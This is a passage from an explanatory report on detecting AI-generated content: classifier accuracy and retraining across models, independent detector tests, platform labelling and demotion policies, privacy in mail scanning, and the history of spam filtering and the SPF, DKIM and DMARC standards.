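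The finished classifier gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. As with a watermark detector, raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution begin with a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will accept. Suppose a university sets a cap of 0.5% and runs the classifier on 1,000 essays that it knows people wrote. The cap allows five false positives, so the university puts the threshold just above the sixth-highest score. If that score is 0.83, the classifier will miss every AI essay that scores 0.83 or less.

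Commercial vendors do not disclose their own thresholds through their developer interfaces.

### Why new models require retraining

Nakajima and Mizuno set each of their classifiers to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on a model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. They also trained classifiers only on earlier models from the same company, which is roughly a detection company's position on the day a new model comes out. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 models tested, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. People can run open-weight models without a watermark, so a classifier may be the only way to detect their output.

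The failures coincided with changes in vocabulary. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed more from their predecessors in word choice than any other model did. A model's age mattered less. A classifier trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites from the later Qwen3.8, whereas one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of those from any OpenAI model since GPT-5.

Retraining helps, but covering many models at once means trading missed AI text against false flags on human text. A single classifier trained on all 23 models together wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The researchers also ran 23 separate classifiers and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers had made their mistakes independently, they would have wrongly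 flagged about 21%.

### What independent tests found

To test a classifier fairly, researchers need writing that is certainly human, so they use texts from before ChatGPT. Epoch AI collected 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It then had three recent models write on similar topics, once from a prompt of a few words and once when given five passages by the author they were to imitate.

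In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had a Gemini model write new ones from the same articles. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each of 23 models.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% with a short prompt, 10% when imitating an author |
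| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% with a short prompt, 11% when imitating an author |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | Under 1% with a short prompt, 18% when imitating an author |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 306 | 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 16% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% for GPT-5, 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer |

A university that checks 20,000 human-written essays should expect four false accusations at a false-positive rate of one in 5,000, and 200 at a rate of 1%. Student essays may be harder to judge than journal abstracts, though. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student work. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and programming code.

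Accuracy also varies by product. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on 1,992 human texts, from restaurant reviews to novels, and on their AI counterparts, and found almost no errors. An open-source classifier in the same study wrongly flagged 30% to 78% of human texts, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

The independent evidence on Turnitin, whose software universities use to check student work, comes from a small test of 81 essays by Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. But when AI had written between 15% and 40% of an essay, Turnitin often overstated the share, so a student who used AI for a few paragraphs could look like a much heavier user.

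No test can establish a false-positive rate for recent writing whose authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues collected, including 2.1% of those in chemistry and 26.6% of those in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or their style may trigger more false positives, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

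### Edited text and second-language writers

Karr and colleagues also asked Gemini to improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They asked for rewriting, so the edits went beyond correcting grammar. But the ideas were still the researchers' own, and some universities allow this kind of help.

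The team then put the AI texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" for disguising AI writing. Both detectors missed at least 96% of the disguised texts. A student who openly uses AI to polish her own essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than a student who cheats and pays to disguise it.

Humanizers vary in how well they evade detection, so a detector's success against one gives little assurance that it will catch text rewritten by another. In the 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram still caught most AI text after a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten it, while GPTZero missed about half.

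The best-known evidence of bias against second-language writers dates from 2023. Do recounts in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays from an English proficiency exam. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts from an English editing service, where one of the three researchers works, and on versions edited by native speakers. On the texts written before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

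Human editing also raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. So polishing the English can make some detectors more likely to flag human writing as AI-generated and others less likely. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, so their findings may not apply to those products. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin's own analysis found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than 300 words.

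### Pictures and video

During the 2024 US election campaign, the organisation TrueMedia ran a detection tool for political images with a reported accuracy of about 90%, according to *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* The newsroom in the earlier example had 900 genuine pictures and 100 AI ones. If the tool was 90% accurate on both kinds, the newsroom would catch 90 of the AI pictures but also wrongly flag 90 genuine ones.

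TrueMedia also worked closely with companies that make image generators to develop the tool, so its results are weak evidence that an outsider could do as well without their help.

For video, Nvidia has released a classifier that does not need a watermark and should work on videos from many companies' models. It is a product for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, but anyone can try a demo. The European Broadcasting Union got mixed results from the demo and published no figures.

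### What model providers can still do better

A provider can generate training examples from its model before releasing it, and Muse-Glimmer shows how much this could help detection. The classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on earlier Meta models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%. Epoch AI had used the Pangram version they tested in June 2026, before Muse-Glimmer came out in August, so that version could not have been trained on the model's public output. Pangram retired it on 30 September.

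A provider's head start usually ends when its model comes out, because anyone can then collect examples of the model's text. The provider's terms can still discourage people from using them. Nakajima and Mizuno left Claude out of their study as a precaution because of Anthropic's requirements for the use of its outputs, although Epoch AI included Claude in its evaluation. Training a competing detector on Claude's text may be riskier for a company than testing an existing detector on it.

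A company that develops a language model may still fail to build a good classifier for AI text. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

Stored conversations give providers a more lasting advantage. A classifier can estimate whether AI shaped an essay's wording, but a provider with a log could see whether the student pasted in her own draft or asked for a whole essay. A student's drafts and version history can also show how much she contributed, so *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* slightly overstates the advantage when it argues that only the companies with the prompts can report this. But no independent company can search OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs, so a student who wanted such a search to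 clear her name would depend on the provider.

### Google's classifier for other companies' images

Google has another advantage, because it can sell detection through the cloud service that many businesses already use. In May 2026 it previewed the AI Content Detection API, which classifies images sent by a customer's software. The API looks for pixel artefacts, noise patterns and unusual frequencies, and it covers images from other companies' models as well as Google's own.

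The first partners included Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API*. Google suggested uses such as sorting feeds and preventing insurance fraud. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* lists the API as a private preview that customers must apply to join, and Google does not appear to have released it more widely as of early December 2026. The API is separate from the public SynthID Detector that Kohli announced in October.

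Google gives no error rates in its documentation and tells customers not to remove content or punish a user based on a result alone. People without access to the API cannot test whether it works equally well on images from Google and from its rivals. A platform that wants an independent answer has to find another supplier, but for a customer already using Google's cloud, convenience is a reason not to look for one.

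### Turnitin's position in universities

Independent detection companies can become gatekeepers too. Turnitin was the main supplier of plagiarism checks to universities long before ChatGPT, and in 2021 it proposed to buy Ouriginal, its last major competitor. *Academics fret as Turnitin nears monopoly on plagiarism checks* (Times Higher Education, 2021) said the deal would bring Turnitin close to a global monopoly in academic integrity services. Australia's competition regulator worried that Turnitin was removing its most promising rival. A commissioner told The Market Online that, apart from Blackboard's SafeAssign, no other company had established a competitive presence in Australian higher education.

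The purchase went ahead, and Turnitin moved Ouriginal's customers to its own products, according to Sacra's *Turnitin Consolidates Assessment Workflow*. The market research firm ListEdTech counted more than 18,000 clients in over 150 countries for the combined company.

Turnitin released an AI detector within six months of ChatGPT's debut, according to CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025). Sacra's *Turnitin monetizes AI detection* explains that Turnitin could add the detector to universities' existing purchases because it already had campus-wide contracts and links to course software. GPTZero had to build up from individual teachers' subscriptions. GPTZero earned $16 million to $24 million a year, while Turnitin's total revenue in 2024 was about $203 million, according to Sacra's *Turnitin's Institutional Bundling Advantage*.

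Turnitin also has data that a newcomer would struggle to match. By 2021 its databases held more than 1.4 billion student papers, the student newspaper Honi Soit reported, citing the regulator's findings. All of them predate ChatGPT, so they would be good examples of human writing for training a classifier, if Turnitin's agreements allow that use. Student essays from those years are hard to obtain, unlike journal abstracts.

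A single vendor's design choices can affect students at thousands of institutions. Turnitin, for example, does not report AI scores below 20%, to reduce false accusations. Pangram has begun to affect researchers similarly. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used it to screen submissions to one track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

However, customers can stop using a classifier or switch to another. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 750 of its 75,000 papers, and it switched Turnitin's detector off. It could also have bought another company's classifier, whereas a university that distrusts Anthropic's watermark detector can't get the same check from another supplier.

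### A second opinion on a watermark

Some classifiers do not require a vendor's permission. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a study of 5.1 million web pages, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram themselves. Its developers built it on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, but neither Pangram nor Meta can see or refuse a check that somebody runs on their own computer. However, another open detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of the AI text in the study's non-English benchmark, so it would be little use for the Dutch edition of the Ghent newsletter.

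Different classifiers can disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, and they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram found AI and GPTZero did not. An accused writer can therefore get a real second opinion, though she may have no way to show which classifier is right.

Pangram's error rates in the study by Nakajima and Mizuno suggest that its flags are reliable, but that how much to trust a pass depends on which model did the rewriting. Suppose AI rewrote 10% of the abstracts a journal receives. If the rewrites all came from GPT-5, an abstract that Pangram passed as human would have a 0.7% chance of being an AI rewrite. If they came from Muse-Glimmer, the chance would be 8.1%, barely lower than the 10% before the check. With either model, an abstract that Pangram flagged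 would have a more than 99% chance of being an AI rewrite.

A classifier can therefore help expose AI text when a provider denies making it, restricts its detector or does not use a watermark. It cannot show which company's model wrote the text or prove that a watermark is forged. However, if the classifier reliably detects the model in question, a result that finds no AI text could help an innocent writer. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram detected all 99 of Claude Opus 4.8's passages from short prompts and 94 of the 99 that imitated an author. A student whose essay Anthropic's detector attributed to that model could reasonably cite such a result from Pangram in her defence, but somebody would have to repeat the test before she could do the same for a newer Claude model.

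## How a detection result becomes a label, a demotion or a block

When a detector flags a post, a song or an email, the service that carries it decides whether to ignore the flag, add a label, show the item to fewer people or take it down.

### From upload to decision

Suppose the publishers in Ghent post their town hall photograph on a social network. They upload the file straight from ChatGPT, so the Content Credential is still attached. A network that used every available method would go through these steps:

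1. Read the metadata. The credential records that an OpenAI tool edited the picture. Any program can read this, though the network needs C2PA's trust list to tell a recognised signer from an unknown one.
2. Look for watermarks. The network can check for its own watermark without help, but for the SynthID watermark in this picture it needs OpenAI or Google.
3. Run a classifier, which the network may have built itself or may rent from a company such as Pangram.
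4. Combine the results with whatever the publishers declared when they uploaded the picture.
5. Choose a consequence under the network's own rules.
6. Notify the publishers and hear any appeal.

A social network needs an AI provider's cooperation only to search for other companies' watermarks. OpenAI's rate limits would make it hard to check every upload this way. When OpenAI's tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive, so the network would learn nothing about most files it sent.

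The rule for combining results can matter as much as the detectors. Suppose 60% of AI pictures carry a watermark that the network can read, and its classifier catches 90% of AI pictures, whether or not they are watermarked. The network catches 96% of AI pictures if it accepts either signal, but only 54% if it requires both.

However, requiring both signals protects genuine pictures. Suppose the watermark detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the classifier wrongly flags 1%, and their errors are independent. Acting on either signal would wrongly flag about 1.1% of genuine pictures, while requiring both would wrongly flag about one in 100,000. A careful network might therefore label a picture on one signal and remove it only on two. It would then almost never remove a picture made by a model that adds no watermark.

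### What the large platforms do

In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labeling realistic AI videos whose creators had not said whether they used AI, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists three triggers for these labels: the use of YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA metadata in the file, or a finding by its internal detection systems.

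A creator who thinks YouTube's detection systems mislabeled a video can usually remove the label by answering "No" to a question about AI use. That doesn't work if the video was made with YouTube's AI tools, contains C2PA metadata or was labeled after a manual review. YouTube's announcement limits the metadata rule to fully AI-generated files, but its help page does not. The label alone does not affect recommendations or earnings, though YouTube can remove videos or suspend payments if a creator repeatedly fails to disclose AI use.

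Meta went further on 2 December 2026. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram now limit the reach of realistic AI content that its creators have not labelled, and stop recommending repeat offenders to new people. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), the labelling rule previously covered only video and audio but now includes still images. It exempts obvious fantasy and minimal edits, so Meta would have to decide whether an edit such as removing a van counts as minimal.

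A creator whose post has lost reach can either declare that AI made it or ask for a review. A photographer whose picture was wrongly flagged could make it eligible for recommendations again by falsely declaring AI use, but a review could take so long that the public loses interest in the news the picture shows.

TikTok combines creators' own labels with Content Credentials and detection models, and says this had helped it label more than 1.3 billion videos by late 2025. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a watermark that only TikTok can read, which it planned to add to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. If a video loses its credential, TikTok can still recognise it from the watermark, but a rival platform cannot. In the same announcement, TikTok said it would test a setting that lets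 people see less AI content.

None of these explanations from YouTube, Meta and TikTok mentions sending uploads to a competitor's detector. YouTube may not need to, because its owner, Google, can already read the SynthID watermarks that several companies use. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and a public detector for it. The EBU describes a Reuters test in July in which the detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

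### Marks that platforms don't read

Platforms have often failed to use even the marks they could read on their own. In March 2026, Indicator reported on more than 200 images and videos it had made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In an October 2025 audit of the same platforms, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

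Some of the failures came from incompatible metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta AI recorded the origin of its pictures in ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex credentials.

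At that time, the platforms' neglect limited labelling more than any provider's refusal to cooperate. The publishers' photograph might have gone unlabelled on Instagram even with a valid credential attached. Meta's new penalties give it more reason to improve its detection, but the audits were done before the penalties changed and can't show whether detection has improved.

### Services that demote AI content

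Deezer, a French music streaming service, treats AI music more severely than YouTube treats AI video. Its classifier looks for inaudible traces that music generators leave in their output. Deezer has used the classifier to keep AI tracks out of recommendations since January 2025 and to label them for listeners since June 2025.

By June 2026, Deezer was receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the company's classifier misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At those rates, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human tracks on a peak day.

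In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that fraudsters use to generate royalties and AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. A track that Deezer never recommends is more likely to go six months without a listener, so a wrong flag could eventually lead to deletion. The announcement doesn't describe any way for musicians to appeal.

Deezer has sold its detector to other music businesses since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to identify AI songs in its charts. An error by Deezer can therefore affect a musician on other services. Deezer, a streaming company, is the gatekeeper here because it has its own classifier and needs no key from the companies whose music generators it detects.

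Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-made videos in its Spotlight feed in July 2026. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible, but Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) does not include the same assurance for videos edited with other companies' tools. Snap was also an early partner for Google's AI Content Detection API. It has not said whether it uses that API for Spotlight, but if it does, a model provider's classifier would influence which videos people see.

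LinkedIn targets dull posts rather than AI use itself. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop — and AI Comments* explains that the site usually leaves low-quality posts up but may stop them spreading far beyond the author's immediate network. LinkedIn told reporters that this and other changes had cut views of what it classes as AI slop by 40%, according to TechSpot. The company also claimed 94% accuracy in early tests but published no false-positive rate, as Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026) points out.

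Smaller services tend to rely on an outside classifier. Readers of the newsletter platform Substack can ask Pangram to scan any post of more than 100 words, and Net Influencer reports that writers can remove results they believe are wrong. Some writers who don't use AI still fear for their reputations, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is trying out automatic labels based on Pangram's score.

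### What a mail filter would get wrong

No major mail service has announced that it filters messages because AI wrote them, and no public evidence shows that any does. The same is probably true of the large messaging apps. People who want such a filter have to add it themselves. In September 2026, Pangram released an optional tool for Gmail that labels incoming messages as "AI" or "Mixed". Users can also have it archive AI messages or send them to spam (Gil, 2026, *Pangram Can Now Check Your Gmail for AI Slop*).

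Suppose a mail company applied a filter like this to everyone. It handles 10 million messages a day, of which AI wrote 5%. The filter catches 90% of the AI messages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones:

| | Written by AI | Written by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500,000 | 9,500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 450,000 | 95,000 | 545,000 |
| Not flagged | 50,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,455,000 |

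People wrote 95,000 of the 545,000 flagged messages, or about 17%. A false-positive rate of 1% produces this many errors because there are 19 human messages for every AI one. If AI wrote only 1% of the mail, the same filter would flag 90,000 AI messages and 99,000 human ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

A better classifier would greatly reduce the number of false flags. In the test by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram wrongly flagged one in 5,000 human-written abstracts. At that rate, the mail company would wrongly flag 1,900 messages a day instead of 95,000. But many emails are shorter than the 100 words that Substack requires for a scan, and short texts give a classifier less evidence.

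Appeals could not easily repair the damage. If all 95,000 senders complained and each case took five minutes, the company would need nearly 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Most senders would not know they had something to appeal, because a mail service seldom tells them that a message went to the junk folder.

People would also want many of the correctly flagged messages. The English edition of the Ghent newsletter is AI text because Claude translated it, but its readers subscribed to it. A label would let them decide whether to read it, whereas a block would keep it from reaching them.

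### Who gets to read the message

A remote detector can check a message only if somebody sends it the text. Pangram says it keeps no email data after processing and does not receive the sender, recipient or subject line. These limits are sensible, but the body of an email often names people. The sender has not agreed to the check and has to trust a company they may never have heard of. Another Gmail add-on, scanE, sends message text to a detector run by a different company, Sapling.

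The exposure would be much greater if a mail company checked every message for Claude's watermark. The detector needs the actual words rather than a hash, so Anthropic would have to receive all 10 million messages a day, even though people wrote 95% of them and other companies' models may have written much of the rest.

Google would have an advantage in checking email for Gemini's text. Gmail's servers already process messages in readable form, and Google has the key for detecting Gemini's text watermark, so it could run the check without showing anyone's mail to another company. A rival mail service would have to send its customers' messages to Google for the same check, and Google would have to agree to accept them. There is no evidence that Google runs such a check.

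The recipient's phone or the mail company's server can run an open classifier or verify a Content Credential without sending the message to the AI provider. A phone can't safely check for a secret-key watermark, because someone could extract the key. Spammers could also download the classifier and rewrite their messages until it stopped flagging them.

With end-to-end encryption, local checking is the only option that keeps a message private. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt each message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the company that runs the app can't run a detector on the text. The recipient's device could check the message after decrypting it, and if the result stayed on the device, nobody else would learn anything.

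That protection would disappear if the app forwarded the text to a remote detector, whose operator could read a conversation meant for two people. Even if the app reported only the result, the service would learn something about a message it was not supposed to see. The company could later extend the same reporting system to other kinds of content.

### When a missing mark looks suspicious

None of the services described here says it penalises a file merely for lacking a mark. That could change as marks become more common, but it matters a great deal whether the marks are on AI pictures or genuine ones.

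Consider 1,000 pictures, half from AI tools and half from cameras. Suppose that 90% of the AI pictures carry a mark, which leaves 50 without one. The chance that an unmarked picture came from AI then depends on how many cameras sign their photographs:

| Genuine photographs with a signed record | Unmarked AI pictures | Unmarked genuine pictures | AI share of unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 | 9% |
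| 80% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 67% |

If only AI companies mark their output, a missing mark is mild evidence that a picture is genuine. Once nearly all cameras sign their photographs, a missing mark becomes evidence that the picture is not genuine, and a platform might reasonably start to demote unmarked pictures. In the last row of the table, a third of those pictures would still be genuine.

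Those photographs would come from people with old or cheap phones, from photographers whose camera makers charge extra for signing, and from witnesses who removed the metadata for their own safety. A picture from a war zone could easily be one of them. People can already dismiss real pictures as AI without pointing to missing metadata. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes a photograph of a charred body from the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. Some observers called it an AI fake, and by the time experts judged it probably real, the doubts had spread widely.

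### Small providers and open-weight models

A small AI company can watermark its content cheaply with Meta's open-source tools, which can mark the finished output of any model. But a mark helps only if platforms look for it, and Pinterest failed to recognise Google's credentials. A start-up with its own watermark would have to persuade each platform to add a detector for it.

Many larger companies have not provided a detector either. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 AI generators that each had at least a million monthly visitors, and seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector for a platform to query.

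Open-weight models are a harder problem because people who run them at home can leave out the watermark. Honest users can still disclose their AI use to YouTube or Meta without anyone's permission, but the platforms have to rely on classifiers to catch users who hide it.

If platforms distrusted all content without a mark, honest users of open-weight models would come under suspicion along with dishonest ones. They could avoid this by switching to a large provider whose marks the platforms recognise. Detection would then push people towards a few companies, even though no law or contract required them to switch.

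### When the mark itself is costly

A platform that demotes whatever it can identify as AI could also put pressure on the companies that mark their output reliably, because their customers are the most exposed to demotion. Suppose three people each post a realistic AI picture on Instagram without labelling it. One made it with ChatGPT, another with a small service that adds no marks, and the third with an open-weight model at home. If Meta's software reads OpenAI's credential but its classifier misses the other two pictures, demotion would reduce only the ChatGPT user's reach.

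Classifiers can have a similar effect. Deezer says its detector covers the most prolific music generators, such as Suno and Udio, and can add other tools when it has examples of their output. Deezer has also made progress in detecting music from generators it has no examples from. Still, a musician who uses an obscure model probably has a better chance of avoiding the tag.

People who want to hide their AI use therefore have a reason to leave the largest providers. Some ChatGPT users suggested they might do so in OpenAI's 2023 survey. Such departures would reduce the providers' power in the market for generating content, but Google and OpenAI would still control the detectors for their own marks.

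So far, the penalties depend heavily on the platform. Deezer and Snapchat don't recommend fully AI-made work, even when its creator discloses that AI made it. Meta's new penalty on Facebook and Instagram applies to realistic AI content without the required label, so the ChatGPT user in the example could avoid it by disclosing the use of AI.

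## How spam filtering changed who runs email

Spam filters have helped decide which emails people see for about thirty years. In that time the share of organisations that run their own mail servers has fallen, and some of the people who stopped running their own blame the filters. If they are right, AI detection could put similar pressure on small publishers and small AI companies.

### A network that let any server deliver

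Email servers exchange messages through SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982. Suppose the publishers in Ghent run their own server and write to a reader at a university. Their server looks up the university's domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, and finds an MX record, which names the server that accepts the university's mail. It then connects to that server and hands over the message, without anyone having to approve the Ghent server first.

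Until the late 1990s, many email servers passed on mail for strangers by default, according to *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022). *The Death of Decentralized Email*, a history by a former engineer at an email marketing company, describes how spammers exploited this. They gave a company's server one message and a list of thousands of recipients, and the server delivered every copy at the company's expense.

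Administrators closed these open relays and then began to refuse mail from any that remained. They shared lists of offending addresses through DNS, so a receiving server could look up a sender's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, before accepting its mail. Some list operators blocked whole ranges of addresses, including those of properly run servers. A few defended this as a way to pressure the owners of open relays.

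Blocklists are popular because they save work. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam that senders routed through other people's home internet service. Receiving servers refused 36% of the spammers' connections before the sender identified itself, and closed another 40% before receiving the recipients' addresses. At most about 6% of the connections resulted in a delivered message.

### From the message to the sender's record

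Blocklists don't check what a message contains, so administrators added content filters. The first ones looked for suspicious words and characters and blocked a lot of wanted mail. Bayesian filters, which learn from examples, did better. Suppose half of someone's incoming mail is spam, and the word "refinance" appears in 20% of the spam but only 0.5% of the wanted mail. A message with that word is then about 98% likely to be spam. A real filter combines the evidence from many words. A mortgage adviser can train the same program on her own mail, and it will learn that the word is normal there.

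Anyone can run such a filter. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source program, has more than a thousand rules. Small servers can also use greylisting, which first rejects a message with a temporary error. Ordinary mail servers try again a few minutes later, but many spam programs don't. Holzbauer and colleagues found that greylisting cut spam by about half without affecting regular delivery.

Content filters still made mistakes, and mail companies came to rely on the sender's record as well. Yahoo considers the reputation of the IP address, the domain, the server's network and the links in the message. Users add to that record whenever they mark a message as spam. This gives large companies an advantage, because a service with hundreds of millions of mailboxes will already have received mail from most senders, unlike a server with ten users.

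### Three ways to check a sender

A reputation is of little use if spammers can borrow someone else's. SMTP lets a sender put any address in the From line, so engineers developed three standards that rely on records a domain's owner publishes in DNS:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the domain's owner has authorised the IP address that sent the message.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature on the message against the signing domain's public key.
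- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks whether the domain in the From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and gives the owner's instructions for messages that fail.

Legitimate mail can fail these checks. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) gives the example of students who forward their university mail to Gmail. The forwarded message arrives from the university's server, which the original sender's SPF record doesn't list. Similarly, a mailing list that edits a message invalidates its DKIM signature.

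For years, few domain owners used DMARC. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found DMARC records on only 4.6% of the million most popular domains. The standard spread after the largest mail companies began requiring it.

### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
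|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | 1 February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | A "significant volume", with no published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and other consumer addresses |
| Required standards | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Limit on spam complaints | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | None in these rules |

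Google's *Email sender guidelines* set requirements for everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts. Small senders need SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection, matching DNS records for their server and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Bulk senders must let people unsubscribe from marketing email with one click.

Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes sending non-compliant bulk mail to the junk folder first and possibly rejecting it later, but BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported rejection from the first day. Google began enforcement gradually and increased its rejections in November 2025.

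The exact threshold may matter less than it appears. Word to the Wise's *Are you a grown-up sender?* (2024), by a specialist in email delivery, suggests that Google published a number only to avoid arguments and in practice recognises bulk senders much as Yahoo does. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently a bulk sender. If the Ghent newsletter sent one election special to 5,000 Gmail addresses, it would have to follow the bulk rules from then on.

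Small lists can exceed the complaint limit more easily than large ones. Suppose 300 of the newsletter's subscribers use Gmail, and one of them clicks "report spam" because it is easier than unsubscribing. That one click puts the day's complaint rate at 0.33%, which is over the limit. A company that writes to 300,000 Gmail users could receive 899 complaints and stay under it.

The three companies made these standards close to compulsory without a law. By July 2026, 458,467 of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record, according to Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. That is about ten times the 2018 count, although the two counts used different lists of popular domains. Many domain owners did only what the rules required. Google accepts a DMARC record that asks receivers to take no action against failing messages, and fewer than half of the records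 Berezin counted ask for full enforcement.

### Why correct settings are not enough

The three standards are not especially hard to set up, and free software exists for all of them, as noted in *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), published by APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. But a server that passes every check can still have its mail rejected, because the checks show which domain is responsible for a message, not whether anyone wants it.

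Spammers can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for their own domains, or exploit someone else's domain. In May 2025, a small operator on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers described how a spammer gets a plausible sender to send them a message containing spam, then forwards it unaltered to huge numbers of people. The DKIM signature is still valid because the message hasn't changed. Large mail companies therefore have good reason to keep looking at sender reputation.

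A mail server can get a bad reputation because of other addresses on the same network. A New Zealand business owner commented under APNIC's article that his company's mail had been blocked even though its own IP address was clean. A blocklist had listed the surrounding range of 8,192 addresses, which belonged to his internet provider. He said the provider blamed his company, and that the company lost money and its reputation suffered. Some senders in *Shining Light into the Tunnel* likewise received rejection notices with instructions to contact their internet provider because "part of their network" was on a blocklist.

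A new server is at a disadvantage because it has no sending record. Google advises senders to start with a few messages to people who want them and increase the volume slowly. Many homes have dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers reassign from time to time, and Microsoft may refuse connections from them. Rejections can also be the receiving company's fault. An undated notice on Microsoft's support site for senders acknowledged an issue that might cause Microsoft to reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates.

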